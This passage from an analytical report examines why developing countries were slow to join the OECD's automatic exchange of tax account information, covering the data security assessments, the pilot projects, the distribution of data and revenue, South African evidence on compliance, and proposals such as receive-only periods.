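Knobel and Meinzer suspected that some governments did not want the information. They wrote that many leaders and their associates had money hidden abroad and were therefore reluctant to ask for automatic exchange.

The Global Forum wrote in 2017 that the "overriding obstacle is often of a political nature rather than a technical one". In some countries tax officials understood the benefits, but ministers had more urgent reforms to deal with. In others the exchange was sensitive because it might harm certain financial interests. Several developing countries also worried that if they reported foreign depositors, they could lose them to a neighbouring country that didn't.

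The OECD's review of its assistance in 2021 provides some evidence that politics played a role. After the Global Forum invited developing countries to discuss a starting date, some accepted a preliminary evaluation of their data security but then dropped out. The OECD blamed a loss of political will, competing administrative priorities, or both. These countries already had an offer of help, so a lack of outside support can't fully explain why they stopped.

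It is much harder to show that officials delayed joining to protect their own money. Officials with offshore accounts would be unlikely to admit this, and a shortage of funds is a plausible excuse because it is so often true. Rich countries joined even though their elites also hold wealth offshore. But their governments were under pressure from voters, journalists and the G20, while a government that the Forum had exempted could stay out without breaking a promise.

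### Morocco, Senegal and Uganda

Morocco took part in the 2014 survey and had a pilot project with France by 2017. Around 2020 ATAF reported that Morocco was expected to start in 2021, but by 2023 the date had moved to 2025. In 2025 the OECD found that Morocco had still not put in place the necessary legal and technical frameworks. The deadline is now 2028, seven years after the date ATAF reported. The OECD doesn't mention data security as a reason for the delay. Morocco had an experienced partner and years of notice, but it still needed domestic law that only its own authorities could adopt.

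In May 2023, Senegal had not set a date to start exchanging data. It then committed to 2025, which left little more than two years to prepare, and it sent no data that year. The OECD says Senegal is delayed and should begin soon, but does not give a cause. Senegal's security arrangements may have fallen short, or it may have struggled with the final technical steps, so its delay is not evidence for any single explanation.

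Uganda told Knobel and Meinzer in 2014 that it was interested in joining, still had no start date in 2017, then committed to 2023 and sent its first data in 2025. The OECD does not explain the two-year delay, but Uganda is one of the countries with first exchange dates in 2022 or later, for which law and technology were the more common problems.

### How much of the delay came from the confidentiality requirement?

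The OECD stated in 2023 that confidentiality had not been a significant cause of postponement among developing countries that had already set a date for joining, because many of them passed their assessment on time. This is the most direct evidence available, but it comes from the organisation that houses the assessors, and it does not cover countries that had not set a date.

Countries chose their joining dates with the data security assessment in mind. Under the Global Forum's 2017 plan, evaluators would first make a preliminary assessment of a country's data security and estimate how long it needed to meet the requirements. The country and the evaluators would then choose a date when it could expect to start sending and receiving data in the same year. The Forum reasoned that governments would be reluctant to commit if they had to spend money without receiving data in return. If the evaluators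 thought a country needed four years, it would set a date four years away. When it passed on time, the OECD would record no postponement, even though the country had waited four years for clearance.

The best evidence that the requirement was difficult comes from the countries that committed to start in 2017 or 2018. By 2023, ten developing jurisdictions among them had gained clearance to receive data without needing technical help, seven had gained it with help, and eight were still being helped. Those eight had made too little progress because they had large weaknesses, lacked resources and had governments with other priorities. Most jurisdictions in this group were financial centres or large economies, so poorer countries might be expected to find the assessment at least as hard.

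A country that failed the data security assessment could still join, but it would send data without receiving any. Ghana joined this way and probably lost about three years of data because of the requirement. Few other voluntary joiners were in this position. In 2021, nine developing countries that were not G20 members and had no financial centre were exchanging data, and eight of them were already receiving it as well as sending it. The ninth was probably Ghana.

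Some critics give the requirement a much larger role. The Global Alliance for Tax Justice, a coalition of campaign groups, argues in *EOI in Africa* that a flawed review process has found many African countries non-compliant and so denied them the information they most need. This is hard to check because the Forum keeps its findings secret. But only 14 African countries had started exchanging information or set a date to start by the end of 2025. Few of the others are likely to have gone through a full assessment, and most have probably never applied.

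The requirement could still have discouraged them from applying. In 2023 the Forum's staff were helping ten countries that had no date for joining to improve their data security, and only one was ready for assessment. The staff also had limited capacity to help. Until 2019 they had no security adviser of their own and relied on outside consultants.

In May 2023, 44 developing members of the Forum had no date for joining the automatic exchange, and most of them were not waiting for an assessment. Ten had joined the Forum recently and were working on exchange on request first. Another 11 were receiving help to choose a date, ten of which needed help with security. For the remaining 23, a lack of political interest, doubts about the benefits and the total cost are more likely explanations than the assessment alone.

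If the Global Forum had dropped the assessment in 2014 and changed nothing else, most of the voluntary joiners would probably have started only slightly earlier, perhaps by a year or two. They would still have needed a reporting law and a portal, and many countries were late with those. The gain would have been larger for Ghana and the few others that were ready to send data before they could receive it.

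The data security requirement would have mattered much more if the rules had allowed poor countries to receive data without sending any. Morocco, for example, would not have needed a law compelling its banks to report foreigners' accounts, or a portal for those reports. Its main remaining tasks would have been to protect and use the data, so its start date could have depended on how quickly it completed its security work.

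## What did the pilot projects and technical assistance achieve?

The Global Forum first relied mainly on pilot projects to bring developing countries into the exchange, and later on a standard programme run by its own staff. It has named nine countries with pilots, and five of them were exchanging data by the end of 2025. Countries that had only the ordinary help did about as well, so there is little evidence that the pilots were the reason those five succeeded. The help with data security has a better record, although almost every figure about it comes from the Forum.

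### Three plans in seven years

The G20 asked for a plan in 2013, and the Global Forum delivered its roadmap in August 2014, two months after a trial of the new standard with Seychelles. Pilot projects were central to the roadmap. Each aimed to get one country exchanging information and to find an efficient method that others could copy. The Forum invited developing members to volunteer and did not ask them for a start date.

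The roadmap also allowed a pair of countries to begin with less than full exchange. They could start with new accounts held by individuals, for example, or the richer partner could send data for a limited time without getting any back. This would have given a poor country the receive-only start that campaigners wanted. The Forum's later reports on the pilots don't mention any pair that used the option.

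By November 2017, one pilot had finished and six were under way, but 40 developing members without a financial centre still had no date to begin exchanging information. The Global Forum's plan of action that month therefore offered all of them the same process, from a preliminary security evaluation to technical help, with pilots as an addition for "some countries". The Forum could suspend its help if a country made too little progress.

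Four years later, the OECD called the results mixed. Some countries had started exchanging and others were making progress, but several had dropped out after the Forum's staff visited them and wrote detailed reports. Security work took up much of the staff's time from the start, and some governments did not match it with their own resources. In some countries, officials knew too little about the standard to take an active part. The pandemic also forced staff to work remotely.

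In its 2021 strategy, the Forum responded by asking for a political decision earlier. Under the 2017 plan, a government made its formal commitment after the evaluation. Now a finance minister or tax commissioner signs a letter committing the country to the project before the Forum evaluates anything. The government commits to a start date after a second, more detailed assessment. The Forum divided the work into eight modules, starting with the letter and ending with help using the data, and staff start the next module only when the country has made enough progress.

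This saves the staff from writing reports that nobody acts on, but it makes countries with weak political support wait longest. An early evaluation might help a reform-minded tax official persuade a reluctant minister.

The OECD's *Update on the Implementation of the 2021 Strategy* (2023), the Forum secretariat's progress report to the G20, credits the strategy and the assistance behind it with a large effect on commitments. The number of developing countries that had volunteered a start date rose from 10 in 2019 to 21 in May 2023. But 18 of the 21 had already done so in 2021, the year the Forum published the strategy. The rise is better evidence for the methods staff had been trying since 2020, such as remote meetings and more security advisers, or for growing interest among governments, than for the strategy.

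### How a pilot works

Under the roadmap, the Forum looks for a developing country to pair with a more experienced partner in each pilot. The developing country should have high-level political support, some experience of exchanging information on request and a sound approach to confidentiality. The partner should be well advanced in applying the standard and hold data that the developing country wants. The Forum prefers the two to have a regional or economic link, as Albania has with Italy and Morocco has with France.

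The next step is a gap analysis, which compares what the country has with what the standard requires. Officials answer a questionnaire, and experts follow up with more questions and sometimes a visit. The experts find out what banks know about their customers from anti-money-laundering checks, whether the banks already report to the tax authority, and whether that authority can handle encrypted files in the common format. The partners then agree on an action plan with deadlines.

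The government has to turn the standard into domestic law. The Forum's secretariat has model laws and regulations that it helps officials adapt, and it can join their consultations with banks. It also helps the country join the treaty and the multilateral agreement. For the IT system, it advises on the portal through which banks file reports and on the connection to the Common Transmission System. It doesn't pay for equipment or software, but it may discuss where the country could find the money. This limits the help, since buying a portal has been one of the main difficulties for newcomers.

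The security work runs alongside all this and usually determines how quickly the country can proceed. The secretariat's advisers do a preliminary review online, then a detailed one that usually includes a visit. When they think the office is ready, they write a closing report recommending that the country request its formal assessment. The secretariat both coaches the country and supports the team that assesses it, but the assessors come from other members' tax administrations, which limits the conflict of interest.

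After the first exchange, the two administrations are supposed to tell the Forum what errors and difficulties they met and whether the data was useful. Under the roadmap, each pilot was to have a mid-term and a final report for the Forum's members, the World Bank and a G20 working group. The Forum's public descriptions of the pilots give only the names of the partners and, for finished pilots, the year of the first exchange.

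### The nine pilots

The table combines the pilots that the Forum listed in 2017 and 2021 with the years when the countries first sent data. The lists show only that each pilot was under way or finished by then, not when it began.

| Country | Partner | Status of the pilot | First data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | Spain | Finished by November 2017 | 2017 |
| Pakistan | United Kingdom | Under way in 2017 | 2018 |
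| Ghana | United Kingdom | Under way in 2017, unlisted in 2021 | 2019 |
| Albania | Italy | Under way in 2017 | 2020 |
| Georgia | Germany | Under way in 2017 and 2021 | 2024 |
| Morocco | France | Under way in 2017 and 2021 | None by end of 2025; now due in 2028 |
| Philippines | Australia | Under way in 2017 and 2021 | None by end of 2025 |
| Egypt | United Kingdom | Under way in 2021 | None by end of 2025 |
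| Tunisia | Switzerland | Under way in 2021 | None by end of 2025; was due in 2024 |

Uganda is on neither list and apparently started in 2025 without a pilot.

Albania's pilot with Italy led to exchange. The two countries were working together in November 2017, when Albania planned to start exchanging in 2020. The OECD's 2023 list gives Albania's target as 2021 but notes that it began in 2020, so Albania seems to have asked for more time and not needed all of it. It may be the unnamed country in the same report that asked for a three-year delay and needed only two, in which case its original target was 2018. Albania received data as well as sending it, so it had also passed the security assessment.

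Ghana's pilot was less useful because, until 2022, Ghana could send data but not receive it. The project was under way in 2017, but the OECD left it out of its 2021 strategy, which listed three successfully completed pilots and five continuing ones. Including Ghana would have added a country that had paid for a reporting system but still couldn't see its residents' accounts abroad.

Australia was the Philippines' pilot partner by November 2017, but the Philippines had sent no account information by the end of 2025. The project was still running in 2021, and in May 2023 the Philippines still had no start date for exchanges. The OECD hasn't explained the delay, so it is unclear whether the obstacle was the law, the cost, data security or a lack of interest among politicians.

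The roadmap may have made such an outcome more likely. It called for volunteers to give long-term political support and to promise to apply the standard fully "when the necessary capacity is built". A government could do little indefinitely without breaking that promise, and its partner had no agreed date after which it could call the project a failure.

### Did countries with pilots start sooner?

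The Forum hasn't published a comparison, but its lists allow a rough one. They give each country's target year but not when it committed, so the best measure is how far each country missed its target.

In November 2017, seven developing countries that the Forum had not asked to commit had set a start date. Three of them had pilots. Pakistan and Albania started in the year they were then planning, and Ghana started a year late. Of the four without pilots, Azerbaijan and Peru started on time, Nigeria a year late and the Maldives two years late. The average delay was four months with a pilot and nine months without, but if the Maldives is excluded, both averages are four months.

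The 40 countries that had no date for starting exchanges in November 2017 are a harder test. Five of them had pilots then or by 2021, and of those five, only Georgia had started exchanging by the end of 2025. Ten of the other 35, or about two in seven, had started: Armenia, Ecuador, Jamaica, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Rwanda, Thailand, Uganda and Ukraine. If Tunisia had met its 2024 date, the share would have been higher among the pilot countries, so these figures can't show that pilots slowed anyone down.

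Rwanda signed the treaty that underlies the exchange only in 2021 (Global Forum, 2022). It was in the Global Forum's ordinary induction programme for new members, committed to start exchanging in 2025, and did so. The Philippines, which had a pilot, had not set a date.

All four pilot countries that started exchanging by 2020 had set a target date by November 2017, and only one of the five without a date has started since. This suggests that a government's decision to join mattered more than having a partner. But the pilots may have contributed to that decision. For example, work with Italy could have convinced Albanian ministers that a date was realistic, which the lists wouldn't show.

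The comparison also can't show how much assistance helps in general, because countries without pilots usually had assistance too. The Forum had worked with more than 40 developing countries by 2021. A pilot adds a partner administration, whose officials may be able to answer practical questions that the Forum's staff can't. It may also bring money, because the roadmap invited richer countries to fund the projects.

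### Help with data security

The Forum spends more of its resources on security than on any other part of its help with automatic exchange. Reporting laws are much the same everywhere, so staff can adapt a model, but they have to fit security advice to each tax authority's computers, buildings and habits. The Forum hired its first security adviser in 2019 and a second in 2020, and expected a third in 2022.

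The advisers offer something close to a mock assessment. An office that is already fairly secure fills in a draft of the questionnaire that the real assessors use. The advisers then annotate its answers, list the gaps under each requirement and recommend fixes. An office with very weak security works on the basics first and fills in the questionnaire later.

The advisers also rate each security measure on a four-level scale. A measure is "not started" if it doesn't exist, "intuitive" if people do it without a written rule, "documented" if it has a management decision and procedures behind it, and "managed" if it is in use and the office measures whether it works. If a guard at the invented island office checked visitors out of habit, that measure would be "intuitive".

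The OECD gives the example of an unnamed tax administration that the Forum helped from November 2020. By July 2021, the administration had moved most of its measures from the two lowest levels to "documented", and the advisers judged that it had convincingly met most of the requirements. This was fast progress, but the OECD chose the example, so it may not be typical, and a documented control can still fail if staff ignore the procedure.

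By May 2023 the Forum had 11 security guides and templates for its members. They include policies on remote access, the use of personal devices and fixing software vulnerabilities, as well as a job description for a security officer and a register for recording risks. A template saves a small office weeks of drafting, but if the office adopts it without changes, the rules may cover equipment it doesn't own and omit older equipment it still uses.

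The most useful idea for the poorest administrations may be the "secure perimeter", on which the Forum issued guidance in 2023. The tax authority sets up a highly protected room, network or both, and receives, stores and analyses foreign data only there. The rest of the authority can then improve its security more slowly. Ghana's authority, for instance, would not have to replace the computers in every regional office before it could safely receive data from Jersey. But only staff with access to the perimeter can work directly with the data, so auditors elsewhere depend on them to find cases.

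Security officers can also ask each other for advice through a network that the Forum started at the end of 2021. By May 2023 the network had 210 members from 69 jurisdictions, 33 of them developing countries. In May 2026 the Forum added a 15-month leadership programme with participants from 25 jurisdictions, according to the OECD. They practise an information security officer's tasks, such as managing risks and choosing and monitoring controls, in realistic scenarios. The programme could help offices that have never had an information security officer, if the people it trains stay in the job.

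### Did the security help work?

The best evidence comes from the seven developing jurisdictions due to start by 2018 that gained clearance with help. The OECD reported in 2023 that all seven had failed their first assessment. In 2021 it had put the number at eight, and it didn't explain the change. Because these jurisdictions had failed before, the help probably contributed to their success, though extra time and the prospect of receiving data may also have helped.

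Eight others in the same group had made too little progress despite help. The Forum resumed work with five of them under its newer approach and hoped they would qualify in 2023 or 2024.

Later results look better. All eight developing countries due to start between 2019 and 2022 had received help, and all eight had clearance to receive data by May 2023. But there were no unaided developing countries from the same years to compare them with. Comparing the aided and unaided jurisdictions in the earlier group would also be misleading, because the help went to those that had failed.

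Help can also get a country to send data without enabling it to receive any. Dominica, which had no listed pilot project, had committed to start in 2018. In 2020, reviewers found that its legal framework was not in place. The Forum drew up an action plan with Dominica in early 2021, and by September the country had corrected its laws and sent its first data. Five years later, Austria still listed it as a send-only jurisdiction. Dominica may have chosen that status, but if it did not, its partners gained more from the help than it did.

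### The scale in 2025

The Forum gave direct assistance to 75 jurisdictions in 2021 and 91 in 2023, according to the Global Forum's *Enabling Global Progress in Tax Transparency* (2024). RegFollower reported that the number was 111 by 2025. These included 88 developing countries that received intensive support, up from 75 two years earlier, according to the OECD's *Global Forum's tax transparency capacity building programme reaches new heights in 2025* (2026).

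These totals cover much more than the automatic exchange, including help with exchange on request, joining the treaty and rules on who really owns companies. For the automatic exchange alone, the OECD counted more than 55 jurisdictions in 2022. In May 2023, 31 developing countries were receiving help with security. If the Forum still had only three security advisers, each had about ten countries to help, as well as templates to write and courses to teach.

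The OECD reported that the programme trained 20,062 officials in 2025, but its figures for events, online courses and local training add up to 22,062. Some officials may have taken part in more than one kind of training, or one of the numbers may be wrong. Attendance figures also don't show whether the officials' offices used the training.

Countries that received assistance in 2023 rated it 4.7 out of 5. The score shows that officials valued the help, but they had paid nothing for it and might need it again, so they had little reason to be harsh. The Forum also has a reason to present the programme favourably, because donors pay for it. In its 2023 report to the G20, the Forum described its results as strong and asked for more resources.

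There is little independent evidence of what the pilots and assistance achieved. Urinov predicted in 2015, before any pilot had finished, that strict requirements would keep most developing countries out of the exchange for some time. Even with assistance, 42 developing countries still had no start date at the end of 2025, so his prediction has not been disproved. But he was writing about the standard itself, and his forecast doesn't show how many countries would have joined without help.

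The Global Forum considers a country's political and organisational engagement the most important factor in whether assistance succeeds. The record of the pilots is consistent with this view, but the view also lets the Forum attribute any failure to a country's lack of engagement. To test it, outsiders would need the mid-term and final reports that the roadmap promised, the cost of each project, and the dates on which each country asked for help, committed and passed its assessment. The Forum could publish most of this without revealing weaknesses in any tax authority's data security.

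## Did the standard mainly serve rich states?

Critics who say that the CRS mainly served rich states may mean that rich states wrote the rules, received most of the data, or gained most of the revenue. These are separate claims, because a government could collect a lot of tax under rules it had no say in, or receive millions of records and never use them. Rich states did lead the drafting, and they received about four fifths of the data by value. They also report most of the revenue, but the revenue figures are weak, and developing countries' share of the revenue is larger than their share of the data.

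### Who wrote the rules?

The OECD, which wrote the standard for the G20, had 34 members in 2014, nearly all of them rich. Other states could observe its tax discussions. According to Urinov, formal recommendations, public scrutiny and blacklists then put these states under pressure to comply with what the members had agreed.

The largest developing countries were insiders, since Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa and Türkiye belong to the G20. Financial centres also had influence because they held the data that other countries wanted. Singapore said it would accept the standard only if its partners reciprocated. The Swiss government said it had actively helped design the standard. After the multilateral agreement opened for signature in October 2014, a Bahamian minister said the country "got everything it wanted". Countries such as Malawi and Senegal had nothing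 comparable to bargain with.

In 2014 the Tax Justice Network objected to the reciprocity rule, the confidentiality rule and the choice of the OECD as the standard's author. It proposed "staged reciprocity", under which developing countries would receive data during a grace period while they built the capacity to send it. It also objected to a clause in the OECD's model agreement that lets a sending state impose its own secrecy rules on the recipient if they are stricter. It accepted that such clauses could help where a constitution would otherwise block the exchange, but feared that tax havens would use them as a pretext for refusing poorer countries. The Global Forum's shared assessment has since replaced much of individual senders' own judgement about confidentiality.

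The Tax Justice Network wanted a stronger United Nations tax committee to write the rules. The existing committee had 15 members from developing countries and 10 from developed ones. Urinov thought the proposal unrealistic. The committee met once a year and often copied the OECD's updates into its own model treaty. It had little money or staff, while the OECD's tax centre employed about 100 people.

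But governments had decided how strong the UN committee would be. When the UN Secretary-General asked them in 2011 whether to upgrade it, the developing countries' group supported the idea and every OECD member except Chile and Mexico opposed it, partly because it would duplicate the OECD's work. So the committee's weakness is a poor argument for leaving the rules to the OECD. The dispute has since moved to a UN tax convention, and governments are due to agree on its final text in mid-2027, according to the Tax Justice Network's *The State of Tax Justice 2026* (2026).

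Urinov concluded that the new regime was meant for a regular flow of information mainly between tax havens and some developed countries. He still urged developing countries to join, because they would do worse negotiating alone. Mexico began asking the United States in 2009 for data on Mexican residents' bank interest. The United States had shared similar data with Canada since 1997, but it feared that depositors would leave its banks. It agreed only when it wanted Mexican data under FATCA.

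The official case for the standard rests on membership, consent and the protection of taxpayers. Developing countries make up 56% of the Global Forum's members and contribute to its peer reviews and policy work, according to RegFollower's summary of the Forum's 2026 report on its assistance. However, the Forum did not write the standard, and a majority of its members can't introduce staged reciprocity, because changing the multilateral agreement requires consensus among its parties.

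On consent, the OECD points out that the countries exempted in 2014 set their own timelines. But every member of the Global Forum commits to the standard itself, so these countries can choose only when to apply it.

The argument from taxpayer protection is stronger. The treaty behind the exchange is meant to help states enforce their tax laws while respecting taxpayers' fundamental rights, and a leak in Accra would hurt Ama more than anyone in Jersey. Rich states had their own reasons to insist on data security, but residents of poor countries benefit from it too. This defence doesn't cover reciprocity, since having Ghanaian banks report on Norwegians wouldn't make Ama's record any safer.

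The Global Forum's 2014 roadmap came closest to answering the critics. It acknowledged that developing countries hold a larger share of their wealth offshore than the world average. It promised them time, training and a plan suited to each country to help them meet the rules, but it left the standard unchanged apart from the temporary receive-only option for pilots.

### Who received the data?

In 2024, participating developing countries sent information on 21 million accounts worth €440 billion and received it on 53 million accounts worth €2.7 trillion, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Sees 43% Jump in Developing Countries’ Tax Info Requests* (2026). They received information on about 2.5 times as many accounts as they reported, with about six times the total balance. The accounts they learned about held roughly €51,000 on average, compared with €21,000 for those they reported.

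The OECD's worldwide total of 171 million accounts, worth almost €13 trillion, also covers exchanges in 2024, so the figures are comparable. The shares below are calculated from these totals.

| Flow in 2024 | Accounts | Value | Share of accounts | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent by developing countries | 21 million | €0.44 trillion | 12% | 3% |
| Received by developing countries | 53 million | €2.7 trillion | 31% | 21% |
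| Received by all others | 118 million | About €10.3 trillion | 69% | 79% |

Even if developing countries had sent all their data to richer partners, about €9.9 trillion of the €10.3 trillion in assets reported to those partners must have been reported by other richer partners. Jurisdictions outside the developing group, which include most of the large financial centres, therefore exchanged data with each other on at least three quarters of the total value. Urinov's description of the regime was accurate for most of the assets reported.

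He was less accurate about who would take part. He noted that Brazil, China, India and Russia had not signed the multilateral agreement, but India began exchanging in 2017 and China in 2018, according to the OECD's *Tax Transparency in Asia 2025* (2025).

The OECD's headline totals put all developing countries, from Rwanda to China, in one group. Regional figures for 2025 give a rough idea of who receives what.

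| Region | Jurisdictions | Accounts received in 2025 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | Nearly 3 million | €259 billion |
| Latin America | 10 | Over 5 million | €463 billion |
| Asia | 15 | 76 million | €4.1 trillion |

The African figures come from the OECD and the Latin American figures from RegFollower. The Asian figures come from the OECD's *Further advances on tax transparency brought Asian countries EUR 1.6 billion* and include rich members such as Japan and Korea.

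Africa and Latin America together received information on about 8 million accounts worth some €720 billion. That equals 15% of the accounts and 27% of the value reported to all developing countries a year earlier. The true shares are probably somewhat lower, because the African figure includes Seychelles, a high-income country, and the total for all developing countries may have grown in 2025.

That leaves about 45 million accounts worth €2 trillion for developing countries in other regions, mainly Asia and eastern Europe. China, India, Indonesia and Türkiye have by far the largest economies among them, so they probably received most of this data. No low-income country had started exchanging by 2024, so none received data on any of the 171 million accounts.

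Rich countries would receive most of the data even under fair rules, because their residents own most of the world's financial wealth. The test is whether developing countries receive as much as their residents' offshore wealth would predict. Johannesen (2024) estimates that offshore wealth is around 10% of GDP at every income level. China and India alone produce about a fifth of the world's output, so a 21% share of the reported value for all developing countries looks low. But Chinese limits on moving money abroad may explain much of the gap, and the estimates are too rough to show that banks are failing to report residents of developing countries.

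The figures also show that rich states gain little data by insisting on reciprocity. If all developing countries had stopped sending data in 2024, their partners would have lost at most 12% of the accounts and 3% of the value. The large economies and financial centres among them probably supplied most of that. A small, poor country contributes almost nothing to other countries' tax enforcement. This is good evidence for staged reciprocity, as long as countries that attract foreign deposits have to send data from the start.

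Joining does not guarantee that a country will make much use of the data either. The Global Alliance for Tax Justice describes a gap between formal inclusion and effective access in Africa, and notes that two countries sent 79% of the continent's requests for information in 2024. That figure covers exchange on request, but an authority that rarely requests information will probably also struggle to follow up on data it receives automatically in bulk.

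### Who gained the revenue?

Members of the Global Forum have identified at least €135 billion in additional revenue since 2009, including €48 billion (36%) in developing countries, according to the OECD. That is well above developing countries' 21% share of the value of the data in 2024. They also accounted for 70% of the €4 billion that members newly reported that year.

The total includes much more than the proceeds of automatic exchange, which began under the CRS only in 2017. It covers tax, interest and penalties from exchange on request, other offshore investigations, automatic exchange and related voluntary disclosure programmes. *Tax Transparency in Asia 2025* lists these sources for the €130 billion that members had identified by the end of 2023.

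| Source of revenue, 2009–2023 | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exchange and related disclosure programmes | €59.5 billion | €36.3 billion |
| Exchange on request and other offshore investigations | €26.3 billion | €8.6 billion |
| Total | €85.8 billion | €45 billion |

One Indonesian case shows that some of this money can be collected without banks reporting anything. Auditors suspected that a palm oil company was shifting profits to a foreign affiliate, which earned a large margin although it acted only as an intermediary. Indonesia asked the affiliate's home country for the affiliate's accounts, received them in less than 90 days and collected about €1.9 million.

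By 2022, nearly all the revenue that the OECD attributes to automatic exchange in developing countries had come from disclosure programmes rather than from using the data. Many taxpayers probably came forward because they knew their account data would be exchanged, so the standard deserves credit for that revenue. But some would have come forward anyway, and the arrears they paid were one-time revenue.

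The totals depend on what tax authorities choose to count. The breakdown above comes from survey replies by 87 members, about half of the Forum, and only 57% of Asian members have a process for measuring the effect systematically. Governments have not necessarily collected the revenue they report as "identified". The OECD says the true total may be higher because not every member measures it. For the same reason, the 70% share in 2024 may partly reflect which countries replied. If the data were complete, all the developed countries together would have found only about €1.2 billion that year.

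In 2024, automatic exchange and related disclosures produced about €200 million of the €1.9 billion that Asian countries raised through tax information exchange. In 2025 they produced about €1.4 billion of €1.6 billion, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Asian Countries Find $1.8 Billion From Tax Information Exchange* (2026). The number of accounts on which Asian authorities received data rose by less than a fifth, too little to explain the jump. Possible explanations are a disclosure programme, a few very large cases or a change in how countries classify revenue.

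The gains are also uneven among developing regions. By the end of 2025, Latin American countries had identified more than €29 billion since 2009 and African countries €4.6 billion. Asian countries had identified €25.7 billion, but that figure again includes Japan and Korea.

Rich states gained 64% of the reported revenue, but the figures can't show who gained most from the automatic exchange itself. They also exclude what each country spent on taking part.

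### One million South African accounts

South Africa received more than one million reports from foreign banks in 2019. In *Does global financial transparency improve tax compliance in developing countries?*, Johannesen, Larsen and Riedel (2026) linked such reports for 2016 to 2021 with individual tax returns and audit records. They found that South Africans held $80–85 billion abroad in recent years, about 20% of GDP and roughly twice earlier estimates. About three quarters of it was in tax havens.

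The researchers tracked how much foreign interest, dividends and capital gains taxpayers declared before and after the reports began to arrive. The total stayed around $200 million a year from 2012 to 2015, doubled to about $400 million by 2017, and remained there until 2020. The number of people declaring more than $100,000 roughly tripled. There was no clear change among those declaring less than $10,000.

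Other changes over the two years could have contributed to the rise, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the exchange caused it. The individual records are stronger evidence. About 2,000 people whose accounts appeared in the first wave of reports had already declared foreign income for 2015, and their declarations continued to match the banks' figures fairly well. Another 5,000 had declared none, and they accounted for the rise. People whose banks began reporting in 2017 or 2018 responded similarly.

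The second group still declared far less than it earned, and only about 20% of its members began to declare any foreign income. For the country as a whole, the banks reported about $800 million a year, twice what taxpayers declared. This gap is partly an estimate, because banks report the proceeds of sales but not the profit, so the researchers had to estimate capital gains from dividends. They found a similar gap when they compared only interest and dividends. If foreign banks missed some accounts, the true gap is larger.

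Poorer account holders hid a larger share of their foreign income, almost 80% at the bottom of the income distribution compared with around 40% at the very top. But the rich had so much more foreign income that the top 1% still accounted for over half of the undeclared total.

### Why half the income stayed hidden

Economists usually explain evasion by comparing the tax a person saves with the risk of a penalty. Suppose the tax rate is *t*, the penalty is *f* for each undeclared dollar, and the chance of detection is *p*. A person keeps 1 − *t* of a dollar they declare and, on average, 1 − *p*(*t* + *f*) of a dollar they hide. Hiding it pays on average if *p* is below *t*/(*t* + *f*). With a 30% tax and a penalty equal to the tax, that threshold is 50%.

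In principle, bank reports should push the chance of detection close to 100%, since the tax authority can compare them with tax returns. Johannesen and colleagues estimated the actual risk by comparing people who declared their foreign income with people of similar income, age and foreign accounts who did not. Those who hid it were only about one percentage point more likely to have their return corrected, on top of a normal risk of around 10%. For the people hiding the most, the extra risk was nearly five percentage points.

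This was partly because of how the authority chose whom to check. People who declared no foreign income were about five percentage points less likely to face an audit or a simpler desk check than similar people who declared it. The researchers think the authority's system, which scored people on what they had reported themselves, treated those who declared foreign income as more complicated and therefore riskier. When the authority did check people who had hidden income, it was about five percentage points more likely to make a correction than when it checked similar people who had declared it.

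Evasion apparently still paid on average, even for people with large accounts, yet many of them began to declare. They may have overestimated the risk, or feared prosecution or publicity more than the penalty. If so, fewer could declare as they learn how rarely the tax authority compares the figures.

### What poorer administrations can take from this

Johannesen and colleagues conclude that automatic exchange can have a significant effect in developing countries even if the tax authority conducts few audits and concentrates on the largest accounts. This suggests that a country can benefit from the data without first building a strong tax administration.

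A small office can also cover most of the money by checking only the largest accounts. The average South African account held just under $70,000, but the median held about $2,800, and the top 1% averaged around $5 million. The top 1%, about 10,000 accounts, therefore held roughly 70% of the money. If the pattern were similar in a country that received 20,000 reports, its officials could cover most of the money by examining about 200 accounts.

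They would first have to find the owners in their own records. South Africa could match only about 60% of the reported balances to a taxpayer in 2019, mostly because reports lacked a taxpayer number. Evaders don't seem to have withheld the numbers deliberately, since most banks supplied them either for all their accounts or for none. An authority can improve its own software, but it depends on its partners to make foreign banks supply the numbers. The Asian members that reported their automatic matching rates averaged 67% in 2024, ranging from 39% to 93%. A country where many people have no taxpayer number would probably do worse.

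Smaller or poorer countries would probably also gain less than South Africa did. It is an upper-middle-income G20 member whose tax authority holds records on some 15 million people, and its residents have unusually large sums abroad. At a tax rate of 25%, the extra $200 million that they declared each year would raise $50 million, or about 0.01% of GDP. The same share of GDP in a country with a GDP of $10 billion would be a little over $1 million a year, which might not cover the cost of reporting, security and staff.

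That figure leaves out arrears and penalties from disclosure programmes, which can be much larger in the first years. The accounts also earned little at the time because interest rates were low. South Africa collected tax on only half of the income that banks reported, so a country that systematically checked the largest accounts could do better. A small administration would probably raise more by comparing the bank reports with tax returns before choosing whom to audit than by hiring auditors who still choose cases from the returns alone.

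## How else could countries left outside share in the benefits?

Tanzania neither sends nor receives account data, so if Ama lived in Dar es Salaam, the Tanzanian tax authority would learn nothing about her account in Jersey. Campaigners, researchers and governments have proposed several ways to help such countries. Tanzania could receive data for some years before it sends any. Foreign banks could withhold tax on Ama's income and pass it on to Tanzania. Governments could publish how much Tanzanians hold in banks in their countries, without naming anyone. The members of the United Nations could also write new rules together.

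| Proposal | What Tanzania receives | What it must build first | Who bears the risk of a leak | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive-only period | Full records of accounts like Ama's | Secure systems that pass the confidentiality assessment, and a way to match records to taxpayers | Ama and other account holders | Every authority in the multilateral agreement, or each partner separately |
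| Withholding tax | Part of the tax on the income | Almost nothing, apart from a procedure for credits and refunds | Nobody new, if only money crosses the border | The governments of the financial centres, which would have to oblige their banks |
| Published totals | The number and value of all Tanzanians' accounts | Nothing | Almost nobody, if publishers hide very small groups | Each publishing government alone |
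| UN convention | Depends on the final text and later protocols | At least the secrecy rules in the draft | Account holders | A majority to adopt it, then each state that holds data |

### Receiving before sending

The Financial Transparency Coalition's *How to Include Developing Countries in the OECD's Standard* (July 2014) proposed a receive-only period, in which developing countries would at first receive data without supplying any. The OECD would negotiate a timetable for them to start sending it. The Coalition, a network of campaign groups, pointed out that the OECD already let tax havens take part on special terms, by sending data without receiving any. The Tax Justice Network's "staged reciprocity" was essentially the same idea as the receive-only period.

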